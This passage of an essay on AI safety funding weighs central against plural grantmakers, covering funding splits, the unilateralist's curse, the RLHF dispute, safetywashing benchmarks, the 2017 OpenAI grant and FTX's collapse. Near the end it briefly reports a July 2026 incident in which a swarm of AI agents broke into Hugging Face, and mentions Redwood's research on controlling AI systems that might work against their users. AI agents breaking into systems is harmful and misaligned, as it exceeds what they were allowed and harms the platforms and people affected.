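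GiveWell and Good Ventures tried several remedies. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) explains two of them. In "funging", the large donor gives a dollar less for each dollar that a small donor gives, so the small donor's money in effect goes to whatever the large donor funds next. In "splitting", the large donor commits to a fixed share of the funding gap regardless of what others give. Good Ventures at one point paid 50% of the gap and left the rest to smaller donors.

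Splitting can still turn into funging over time. Suppose a large donor pays half of a charity's funding gap each year, and any unfilled gap carries over to the next. If a small donor gives an extra dollar, next year's gap is a dollar smaller, so the large donor gives 50 cents less than it otherwise would have. The year after, it gives 25 cents less. The small donor's gift still gets money to the charity sooner, but adds less and less to the total.

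Donors also disagreed about the right share. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Ben Hoffman objected that splitting treated other donors as opponents, and that Good Ventures was so much richer that its fair share was probably above 80%. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* quotes a reply from GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who expected individual giving to grow but thought it would grow less if Good Ventures always filled the gap. According to GiveWell, Good Ventures dropped splitting in 2016 and began setting a budget that didn't depend on the size of charities' funding gaps.

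AI safety shows why funders' relative size matters. If Coefficient had insisted on paying only half of every project in 2025, the other funders' $157 million could have matched less than 40% of its $409 million, and the rest would have stayed unspent. In 2026, Manifund expects the other funders to have $852 million and Coefficient to have $1 billion, so an even split would be much more practical.

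The problem has already come up between Coefficient and SFF. Around the start of 2023, while one AI safety project was discussing a grant with Coefficient, SFF's speculators gave it $200,000. Coefficient then paid the project's smaller proposed budget minus that $200,000. A member of the project thought this was unfair to SFF, whose money had in effect freed $200,000 for Coefficient's other priorities. Such a deduction is harder to object to when a project has a fixed cost. One researcher whose salary came partly from another grant thought it entirely reasonable for Coefficient to pay only the remainder, since he had no use for more.

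An SFF recommender described a compromise for funders who disagree about the size of a grant. If one thinks a project should get $400,000 and another thinks it should get $800,000, each pays half of its own figure, for a total of $600,000. Neither can then shift the whole cost onto the other. But the method works only if both name their real figures, and a funder that expects to pay half may be tempted to name a lower one. *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (Karnofsky 2016) describes a proposal to combine splitting and funging, which would leave smaller donors some influence without committing the large donor to a fixed share.

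### Building a programme

Supporters of central funding also claim that one funder can build a field in addition to choosing among proposals. A commenter on MathiasKB's post about centralised grantmaking wrote that grantmakers develop new fields and programmes, and need longevity and independence to do it. A training course, for example, achieves more if its graduates can find research jobs, and a new institute needs people to hire. A single funder can pay for the course, see how many good researchers it produces, and then decide how large the institute should be.

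The value of central planning depends on how funding decisions would otherwise be made. Suppose a programme has three parts that are worthless without each other, and a funder approves a good proposal 60% of the time. If three specialised funders each decide on one part, all three parts go ahead only 22% of the time. A single funder that judges the programme as a whole approves it 60% of the time. But if five independent funders each consider every part, all three parts get funded about 97% of the time. Central planning helps most when each part has only one plausible funder, or when nobody will pay for the institute until somebody else has paid for the course.

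The history of science funding offers some support for central programmes. Gigerenzer and colleagues distinguish mission-directed research, where a funder specifies the topic, from curiosity-driven research, where scientists choose it. They write that mission-directed funding has often achieved its goals, but they credit curiosity-driven research with innovations that nobody could have specified in advance. The European Research Council, for instance, funded work on mRNA vaccines for cancer years before anyone needed a vaccine against COVID-19.

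A field built by one funder may also reflect the background of its staff. The head of the Center for AI Policy estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that the funders' teams had four people with a research outlook for every political advocate. The grantmakers didn't necessarily cause the imbalance in the field, since researchers may have applied more often. But the mix of applicants can't explain a funder's choices when it creates organisations itself.

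### The limits of one staff

A large funder that is short of staff should spend most of its hours on the largest grants, and either decide small ones quickly or leave them to someone else. Suppose an investigation takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, for a total of $4,000. That is more than BlueDot's average rapid grant of $3,000, but it is 4% of a $100,000 grant and 0.004% of a $100 million one. If the investigation makes a $100 million grant even 1% more valuable, it is worth $1 million.

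If a funder used the same process for every grant, small applicants would wait weeks for decisions that matter little to the funder's results, while a $100 million proposal would get too little scrutiny. Coefficient can move fast, as it did with its 12-day decision on Jacob Tsimerman's institute, but applicants who aren't a priority may wait much longer. Apart Research, a nonprofit, attributed its need to raise money at the last minute in 2025 partly to Coefficient's limited engagement with its grants. Small funders have delays too. LTFF's managers have mostly been part-time, and the fund told the Center for AI Policy that it had too many applications to give feedback.

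Staffing also limits how much a large funder can give. At Coefficient's current ratio of staff to annual grantmaking, each additional $1 billion a year would require another 70 staff. If it gave more without hiring, it would have to assess grants less carefully, which would weaken the case for its size. Several funders could recruit at the same time, but they would compete for the same few experienced people.

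AI could reduce the human work of assessing grants. Sandström (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had medium-sized open-weight language models score Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Their scores had an average correlation of only 0.22 with the experts' average score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Sandström thought the models might still help with sorting applications or breaking ties. The best current models are much stronger than the ones tested and may do better. Since a two-person fund can use the same models as Coefficient, better models would reduce the advantage of a large staff.

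### Large without being the only one

Suppose Coefficient split into two independent funders with 35 AI safety staff and $500 million each. The effective number of funders in 2026 would rise from 3.0 to 5.4. Each half would still have nearly three times as many people as Longview, enough to employ specialists and have three or four of them judge an important proposal. More readers than that might add little. Wang cites an analysis of 1,561 external reviews in which the average score predicted a funding board's decisions much better than any single reviewer's score did, but with no material gain beyond four reviewers. (It didn't test whether the board's decisions were right.)

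The two halves would lose more in coordination. They would sometimes investigate the same project, and applicants might have to write two proposals. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that scientists spend an average of 116 hours on a proposal to the US National Science Foundation. If the halves never talked, each would have to guess what the other was funding. In the example with two funders and one favourite project, guessing reduces the combined value from 32 points to 27.

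Coefficient is the largest funder but not the only one, so it doesn't fully avoid these problems today. SFF can still fund something Coefficient was about to fund, and a smaller funder can hold back because it expects Coefficient to pay. Coefficient would have to absorb or drive out the other funders to eliminate these problems, but regular conversations between funders would solve much of them with far fewer drawbacks.

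If a large funder were split in two, specialists would be harder to replace. In a narrow subject such as the physical security of data centres, there may be only one or two people who can judge a proposal well and want to be grantmakers. If they work for one half, the other would have to decide without them or ask a rival's employee for advice.

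## Hazardous projects and whether a refusal stops them

People who propose harmful projects sincerely expect to make AI safer, and grantmakers often disagree about whether a plan would do good or harm. Even a correct refusal achieves little if the applicant finds the money elsewhere. How much the unilateralist's curse matters in AI safety therefore depends on which kinds of projects are hazardous and who else would fund them.

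### How a safety grant can do harm

Safety research accelerates capabilities when its results also help people build more powerful systems. Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models, are an example. Without a difficult test, it is hard to tell how close AI systems are to a dangerous ability, but developers can use the same test to find which training methods work best. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations asked for difficult benchmarks that test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in areas relevant to global catastrophes.

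An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. A published method for controlling what an AI model says helps a developer stop it giving dangerous advice, but could also help a government stop it discussing unwelcome facts. The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns of such misuse but opposes halting the research, because badly aligned models already hurt people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique would help malicious or irresponsible people. A funder could ask for the same assessment before paying for the work.

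Publicity about the dangers of AI could attract investors and engineers to it, because it tells people that the technology may soon outperform them at everything. Funders have sometimes been wary of popular communication, though not always for this reason. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, its team was the first to fund Robert Miles's explainer videos about AI safety, while working for LTFF, when other funders were sceptical of technical communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts. The fund considers that first grant one of its better ones. The videos have reached hundreds of thousands of people, but audience numbers can't show whether any of them went on to make AI more powerful.

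Bad policy work can make things harder for everyone else working on the same issue. Asya Bergal, then head of LTFF, listed the dangers in the comments on *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, a forum post from 2022. A project might push a harmful policy, make an issue partisan, or convince policymakers that people who worry about the long-term future are unrealistic or incompetent. It might also occupy an area of policy, so that later groups feel obliged to work through it.

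Another commenter thought funders overrated these dangers and offered Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign for the US Congress as a test case. Flynn ran as a Democrat on themes from effective altruism, with support from two of the party's largest donors. The commenter considered the campaign one of the riskiest things the movement had tried, but saw almost no sign that it had made concern for the long-term future partisan. However, Flynn lost the primary, so Republicans never had to campaign against those ideas.

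A large grant can also make a group grow faster than it can manage. It may hire people before anyone has time to supervise them and take on commitments that it can't easily drop. As a precaution, the 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance typically limited a first grant to between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, with the possibility of a larger renewal once there was evidence of success. Open Philanthropy also discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. LTFF likewise sets a higher bar for organisations than for other projects, because they are more likely to continue after the fund has lost faith in them.

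### The dispute over human feedback

Experts disagree, even in hindsight, about which projects did harm. One well-documented dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 at OpenAI, which received a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

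Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that developing RLHF had helped safety. More ambitious methods, in which AI systems help people judge work they can't judge alone, use much of the same machinery, so it made sense to build the simple version first. Researchers could also learn more about how the method fails by studying a working system than by speculating. Christiano thought others would have developed RLHF soon anyway. He also doubted that making AI less useful was a good way to slow it down, since people would underestimate it for longer and then invest faster once they noticed its potential.

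Oliver Habryka, who had been choosing grants for LTFF, disagreed. He considered RLHF almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought training on good example conversations would have had a similar effect. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically soon afterwards, Habryka took this as evidence for his view, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

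Their estimates were closer than they had seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka thought each extra dollar would speed up AI perhaps three to five times as much as the average dollar, because more of the money would go directly to building very general systems.

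Christiano also made what he called a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. But even a precise figure would not have settled the argument, because neither side could measure how much safety research had gained in return.

Another critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference to safety, and if they wouldn't have, it had done harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has real effects, both good and bad, which have to be weighed against each other. He also accepted that RLHF research isn't automatically good and needs an argument that it addresses important failures.

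A grantmaker considering the same project in 2017 would have had much less evidence. If Christiano and Habryka had each run a fund then and judged the project as they did in 2023, Christiano would have funded it and it would have gone ahead despite Habryka's refusal. That would be an example of the unilateralist's curse only if Habryka was right.

### What benchmarks can settle

Measurement might help with such disputes. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They took several dozen language models and statistically combined each one's scores on ordinary capability tests, such as mathematics and reasoning, into a single number. For models trained to follow instructions, this number captured about 71% of the variation in those scores. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's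 ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. In the table, 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation, and a negative number means that more capable models scored as less safe.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
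| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A developer could improve its score on these by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they warn that researchers have a reason to do the same in grant applications. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), by an LTFF grantmaker, describes a similar case. The application was full of buzzwords and had endorsements from people in the field, but the fund's staff couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research.

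Newer studies support part of this finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other benchmarks of the same kind, although the relationship to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing often ranked models differently. One popular bias test was more closely related to reasoning than to other bias tests.

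Greater capability doesn't reliably improve behaviour, though. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its avoidance of dangerous actions. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on the average harm score, where higher is safer. Safety researchers therefore still have problems to work on that larger models don't solve.

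A funder could try to turn these correlations into a rule. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability was below a set threshold. But the measurement is unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark on which models read records of AI agents' actions and decide which are unsafe. Its headline score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated at 0.85 with the same test in the first nine models, but at only 0.16 in a group of twenty. Ren and colleagues treat anything under 0.4 as low. A fund using that threshold would have rejected work measured this way on the early data and accepted it on the later data.

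The rule also doesn't measure the effects of doing the research, which a funder needs to know, because a correlation across models only describes a benchmark. Training a model to resist jailbreaks scores well under the rule, but it could make the product more attractive to businesses and bring in more investment, which is what Habryka thought RLHF had done. Policy work and training courses have no benchmark. The correlations are most useful as a check on applicants who promise to improve a particular safety score.

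### From Epoch to Mechanize

Even a project that works as planned may lead to something its funder dislikes. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a company that aims at the "full automation of all work" (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022. Epoch had introduced itself as a research organisation that would improve forecasts of advanced AI and support AI strategy, working closely with groups such as Open Philanthropy, which became its main funder. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also worked at Epoch, joined Besiroglu at Mechanize.

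Some people in AI safety called this a betrayal. They said that the founders had accepted money from people who wanted AI to be safer, and that the founders were now using what they had learned to make it more capable. Epoch's reputation was also at risk. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) quoted a post in which one of Epoch's directors sarcastically welcomed the news as a birthday present.

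The case shows that a grant for safety research also pays for skills, knowledge and contacts that people can take to a company with other aims. It doesn't show that Mechanize exists because of the grants. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists xAI, Anthropic and an investment arm of Sequoia Capital among its clients, so the founders could probably have found a commercial use for the same expertise without a grant. Critics also haven't established which of Epoch's results Mechanize uses, if any. Some people in the field think the company is harmless or even useful.

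It is also not an example of the unilateralist's curse. Epoch's main backer was Open Philanthropy, the central funder, so having fewer independent funders would not have helped. To prevent the founders from learning what they learned at Epoch, Open Philanthropy would have had to refuse to fund Epoch and lose all of Epoch's other work.

The company's own funding is better evidence of what a refusal can achieve. Abramovitch and Austin (2026), in *Manifund's Falcon Fund*, wrote that Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, had nudged Erdil to start Mechanize and offered its first investment. Abramovitch later corrected this, saying that Erdil was already starting the company, that it had no trouble raising money, and that the investment only replaced part of another investor's. If that is right, a refusal could have changed who owned the shares, but not whether Mechanize existed.

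### What a refusal prevents

Suppose a project would do an expected amount of harm H if it went ahead, and suppose that when one funder refuses, another backer pays with probability q. The refusal then prevents (1 − q) × H. If finding another backer takes time, the delay may also reduce the harm by some amount D, for example because safeguards have improved by then. The refusal therefore prevents

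(1 − q) × H + q × D

The table compares a newcomer who has few other options with a founder whose project appeals to investors. It sets H at 100 and D at 5. In the third row, the funder also explains its concern, and one in five of the applicants who would otherwise have gone ahead give up the project. All the values are invented.

| What the funder does | Harm prevented, newcomer (q = 0.2) | Harm prevented, attractive project (q = 0.9) |
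|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and any new backer pays at once | 80 | 10 |
| Refuses, and finding a new backer takes time | 81 | 14.5 |
| Refuses, with the same delay, and explains why | 84.8 | 31.6 |
| Pays, on conditions that remove a fifth of the harm | 20 | 20 |

A silent refusal works well against the newcomer's project but poorly against the attractive one, where even a conditional grant prevents more harm. However, a grant costs money and lends the project the funder's reputation, and a founder with other offers can turn down the conditions.

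A funder that wrongly refuses a good project also destroys only (1 − q) of its value, because somebody else may pay for it. A high q therefore makes the decision less important whether the project is good or harmful, so a funder should spend most of its investigating time on risky projects that depend on its money.

An extra funder does the most damage when a refusal would otherwise probably have stopped the project. In the earlier example, each funder approved 10% of bad projects. Adding one such funder raises q for the newcomer from 0.2 to 0.28, so a refusal (ignoring delay) prevents 72 points of harm instead of 80. For the attractive project, q rises from 0.9 to 0.91, and a refusal prevents 9 points instead of 10. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a strong argument against more safety funders only in the case of projects that few people outside the field would support.

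### Who else would pay

Total AI safety philanthropy is small compared with the money in commercial AI. Manifund expects its funders to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. OpenAI raised about $122 billion, roughly 66 times as much, in a funding round earlier in the year, and later added another $11 billion, according to Nairametrics. A funding round isn't a year's spending, and very little of that money is available to outside projects. Still, investors who can supply such sums to one company can easily replace a grant to a start-up they expect to be profitable.

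Those investors have little reason to pay for a policy group or a training course, so q is lower there. The forum post about LTFF and policy gives a rough idea of how much lower. Its author knew of five policy applications that LTFF had refused, one of which had since found funding elsewhere. That matches the q of 0.2 in the table, but five cases known to one person are weak evidence, and some of the other four may have found funding later.

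Cheap projects are also hard to stop because some applicants could pay for them themselves. BlueDot's rapid grants, for example, average about $3,000. A refusal can prevent an information hazard if the research needs expensive equipment or months of salary, but it does little if the applicant already has the hazardous idea and can publish it for almost nothing.

A central funder's caution is therefore most effective against new organisations and work with policymakers, which need steady money and have few places to get it. LTFF sets its higher bar for the same kinds of project. Caution is least effective against commercially useful research, even though capability acceleration is one of AI safety funders' main worries.

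### Newcomers with more appetite for risk

Some people in the field are particularly afraid of new donors from the technology industry. An organiser of a research training programme, who was deliberately arguing one side, worried that entrepreneurs would take their usual risks and fund projects without thinking about the downsides. Start-ups can release a rough product and improve it later, but that approach fails if the first serious mistake is a disaster. A company can also look successful at safety when it has only made AI easier to sell. The organiser thought missing some good projects was safer than funding bad ones.

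*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* supports some of this concern. Several donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident LTFF would fund them and they could act faster. The manager looked into the grants and found that LTFF had already rejected several of those projects. The post's other anonymised refusals include applicants facing credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data, and many of the projects it describes later found money elsewhere. But the examples were chosen partly because they illustrated downside risks, so they can't show how common such cases are.

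In one of the examples, caution would have been a mistake. The grantmaker noticed minor warning signs and started to investigate, then learned that another funder had already paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. As far as the grantmaker could later tell, none of the worries came true.

In the comments, a commenter from Manifund compared early grants to investments in start-ups, where one great success can make up for many failures. Suppose that out of 100 projects, one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest achieve nothing. Funding all of them gains 600. If instead two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything loses 1,000. The commenter thought that real projects were more like the first group.

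These totals assume that nothing happens without the grant. If the harmful projects in the second group would find another backer nine times out of ten, and the good ones would never find one, funding all 100 adds 2,000 points of good and only 300 of harm. If the good projects would attract other backers and the harmful ones wouldn't, funding everything is even worse than it looked. A newcomer therefore needs to ask both who else would fund the projects and how bad the worst one could be.

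People who favour more funders also say that founders in a fashionable field such as AI can usually find somebody to back them. A participant in the forum debate about centralised grantmaking made this argument, and said that refusing risky applications and hoping they disappear is a terrible strategy. The arithmetic supports this view for commercial projects, but it is less convincing for newcomers with few options, because a refusal usually does stop them.

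### What funders say about refusing

Coefficient Giving's public statements on downside risk are fairly general. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it listed "project risks" among its criteria for AI governance grants. It wanted applicants to identify the most serious risks and show how they would respond, but didn't require projects to be free of risk. It did not plan to give feedback on most initial applications. It also suggested that projects needing less than $200,000 a year go to other funders first, but invited them to apply if those funders had rejected them, so a small project refused elsewhere could still seek money from the largest funder.

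LTFF's managers have said more about how they decide, mostly in replies to critics. The fund generally makes a grant if at least one manager is excited about it, and a manager needs strong reasons to veto a colleague's choice. This makes LTFF a polyarchy for most of its decisions. In biosecurity and policy, though, it often asks an outside expert and usually rejects the project if the expert advises against it. A fund can thus require one approval for ordinary projects and more for hazardous ones.

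Applicants found this frustrating. Some said LTFF had told them that their projects had high downside risks but couldn't explain what the risks were, or had told them that an anonymous person had vetoed the grant. The critic who collected these reports feared that if LTFF consulted several experts, their different objections could block almost every policy project. An LTFF manager replied that the fund rarely consulted more than one or two. Bergal confirmed that LTFF sometimes relied on private information about applicants and withheld it from them to protect the source. She added that the policy projects she remembered refusing hadn't seemed to have much upside either.

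The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the grants made through its process, but does not seem to have published a comparable policy on potentially harmful work.

None of the three appears to publish how many applications it refuses because of possible harm. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) comes closest to describing its marginal decisions in *The grant decision boundary*, which lists grants it narrowly accepted or rejected over six months but fictionalises them to protect the applicants. There is also disagreement about why funders usually refuse projects. The LTFF grantmaker who wrote about adverse selection says most refusals happen because the expected results don't justify the cost, while the training organiser thought that large funders mostly refuse projects because they might do harm. Without counts, outsiders can't tell how many hazardous projects central funding stops, or how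 many good ones it stops by mistake.

### Explaining a refusal

The participant who objected to silent refusals proposed that grantmakers instead tell applicants when they think a project might do more harm than good. They would also offer a call with a specialist, who could try to talk the applicant out of the idea or, if that failed, help make it less dangerous. Grantmakers could reserve this for people who seemed likely to continue anyway. Another participant supported the idea, saying that such applicants usually mean well but struggle to interpret vague signals.

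LTFF's grantmaker gave several reasons for not publishing explanations of refusals, including the time they take to write, the anger they can cause among applicants, and the risk that other funders will copy a subjective judgement. Explaining privately avoids the last problem and perhaps some of the anger, but still takes time. The funder also can't reveal what somebody said in confidence, and explaining why an idea is dangerous may show the applicant how to misuse it. In those cases the funder might still be able to say which kind of risk worries it and what change would make the project acceptable.

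Nobody seems to have tested how often such conversations change an applicant's mind. If they succeed one time in five, as in the table, a conversation prevents about 17 further points of harm when q is 0.9, but only about 4 when q is 0.2. A funder with time for only a few conversations should therefore offer them first to the applicants most likely to find another backer.

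## When the central funder is the one that errs

Leaving every decision to one funder removes the bias towards the most optimistic judge, but that funder still makes its own mistakes. In the earlier model, it would back about 16 of every 100 mildly harmful projects (V = −1), and nobody else could fund the good projects it refused.

A single funder's mistakes can also be larger. Its grants share assumptions, for example about how soon powerful AI will arrive, so one wrong assumption can spoil many grants. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a funder's main assumption is wrong and all its money is wasted. The table compares one funder with two that each have half the money.

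| | Everything wasted | Half wasted | Nothing wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Two funders, independent errors | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| Two funders, errors correlated at 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 72% |

All three arrangements waste 20% of the money on average. Splitting the money makes the whole field less likely to go wrong at once, though it doesn't improve anybody's judgement. Splitting is worthwhile if losing everything would be more than twice as bad as losing half.

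### The grant to OpenAI

When people accuse the central funder of a serious mistake, they usually mean the $30 million that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, at $10 million a year for three years, with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director.

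Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its grant to OpenAI on a public page. It wanted to be closely involved with an organisation that employed top researchers and was trying to build AI that would transform the world, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on risk if such AI arrived within 20 years. It expected that the money itself would probably do some good, but it based its case for the grant on the partnership. Karnofsky would visit about once a week, oversee safety and governance with one other director, and argue for alignment research and policy analysis.

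OpenAI at first stressed distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected some might arise. It planned informal yearly reviews and a deeper one after three years to assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did.

OpenAI listed Karnofsky as a director in early 2018, when Elon Musk left the board. By 2019 OpenAI had raised only about $130 million of the $1 billion in donations it wanted, and it set up a company that could take investors' money. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the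 staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

### What critics and defenders make of it

Criticism began within weeks of the announcement. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the $30 million grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. But it was only 3% of the billion dollars OpenAI expected to have, so he concluded that OpenAI mainly wanted the approval of a leading AI safety funder. If the money did matter, he argued, it was expanding an organisation that he thought made AI more dangerous.

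One of Hoffman's readers replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed an endorsement. Another noted that donors had pledged a billion dollars but that OpenAI didn't yet have the money, a point that has held up well. OpenAI spent roughly $32 million in 2017, so the grant's $10 million a year was nearly a third of its budget. If the $130 million total includes the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied 23% of it.

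That doesn't show the grant sped OpenAI up. Somebody who later went through the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have raised its next round and created its company sooner, or its first donors would have given more. On that account, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's turn to investors. Another commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn at a million dollars a draw, with each extra draw another chance at the result that attracts a large investor.

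Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and that this is bad. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also separated the grant from OpenAI's overall record, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

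In 2023 another defender said the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He thought the money was trivial compared with the work of people from effective altruism who had joined OpenAI, and guessed that they had brought powerful AI between six months and three years closer. He didn't think most of them were there because of the grant. But if the grant accounted for even 1% of that speedup, it brought powerful AI two to eleven days closer, about as much as Paul Christiano guessed his own years of work at OpenAI had.

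After Altman's return, critics said the board seat had achieved little, and one wanted everybody involved in the grant kept away from AI safety decisions. A defender answered that prediction markets had shown a real chance that Altman would stay out, and that the critics would have praised the same grant if he had. Others thought the grant was reasonable and the mistake came later, when safety-minded people lost their board seats. One commenter worried about the effect of punishing failed bets, because nobody punishes a funder for the good grants it never made.

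### Why the case settles little

OpenAI's board met in private, so outsiders can't tell what Karnofsky changed there or what the company would have done without him. Even someone who knew would have to weigh any gain in safety against any loss of time, and people in the field disagree about how to do that.

People also discuss this grant because OpenAI became famous. In November 2025 the same funder gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users. Smith reported that Redwood was one of two groups OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach when a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days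 on OpenAI's premises. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that this kind of safety infrastructure would not exist without philanthropy. Anyone who judged the central funder by the Redwood grant would think well of the funder.

If the OpenAI grant was nevertheless a mistake, more independent funders would not have prevented it, because a second funder could have withheld only its own money. A rule requiring both funders to agree might have stopped it, but such rules usually block some good grants too. Independent funders can make grants that the first funder wrongly refused, but they can't cancel a bad grant it has made. The OpenAI case is therefore a better argument for outside checks on the central funder than for independent competitors.

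### Two Coefficients or one twice the size

In July 2026, the founder of an advisory firm for major donors wrote that he would rather see two Coefficient Givings of the present size in 2027 than one twice as big, and gave five reasons.

The first is that grantees depend too heavily on one organisation. A single programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether a group survives, and the adviser has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. He considers funding too concentrated when nobody else could take over as a grantee's main backer. Redwood is close to that position. To replace Redwood's grant, the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have to spend 57% of what Manifund expects it to give in 2026.

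Grantees share this worry. Coefficient Giving reported in 2025 that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. They can't all achieve that while Coefficient supplies more than half the field's money. Some also can't accept money from every other funder. METR, for example, needs distance from the companies whose models it tests, which rules out the OpenAI Foundation.

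Second, he thinks people are more likely to make up for each other's blind spots when they work in separate organisations than when they share an office. Coefficient has said, for example, that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and that it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that work. Coefficient then corrected itself quickly, increasing its funding for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding from $168 million in 2024 to over $1 billion in 2026. But when one funder supplies most of the money, most of the field has to wait for that funder to change its mind.

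The adviser also thinks that one organisation is unlikely to be good at making both $100 million and $100,000 grants, because they call for different deadlines, checks and tolerance for failure. He would prefer a pipeline in which seed funders start projects, mid-sized funders help them grow, and the largest funders expand the best ones. This would help small applicants who now wait in a long queue. However, if each stage had only one funder, applicants would depend on a single funder as much as they do now, and a project would need approval from several in turn.

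A dominant funder also influences what people propose. The adviser compares this to a monopsony, a market with one buyer, in which sellers make what that buyer wants. A dispute from late 2024 shows how hard this influence is to measure. Good Ventures, Coefficient's main donor, had said that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. A Coefficient grantmaker said this should make little difference, because other donors had millions of dollars available for such work and his team had found few promising projects in years of searching. A critic replied that the team didn't know most of the people who could do the work, partly because of Coefficient's and Good Ventures' earlier choices. Either explanation would account for few applications. If the critic is right, counting Coefficient's refusals would miss the work lost because people never applied.

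His remaining reason is that a dominant funder is a single point of failure. A scandal or a sudden loss of money at Coefficient would hurt nearly everybody in the field.

### When a funder collapses

The field has lost a large funder before. The FTX Future Fund began giving in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and committed over $100 million in its first months. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs, and the bankruptcy estate sought money back from some recipients.

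The grants would have lost their money even if the fund had chosen every project well. The fund was also the kind of second large funder that people who worry about concentration want, and it had given budgets to many regrantors, but all of them relied on the same fortune. It helped that another funder remained. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost their FTX money.

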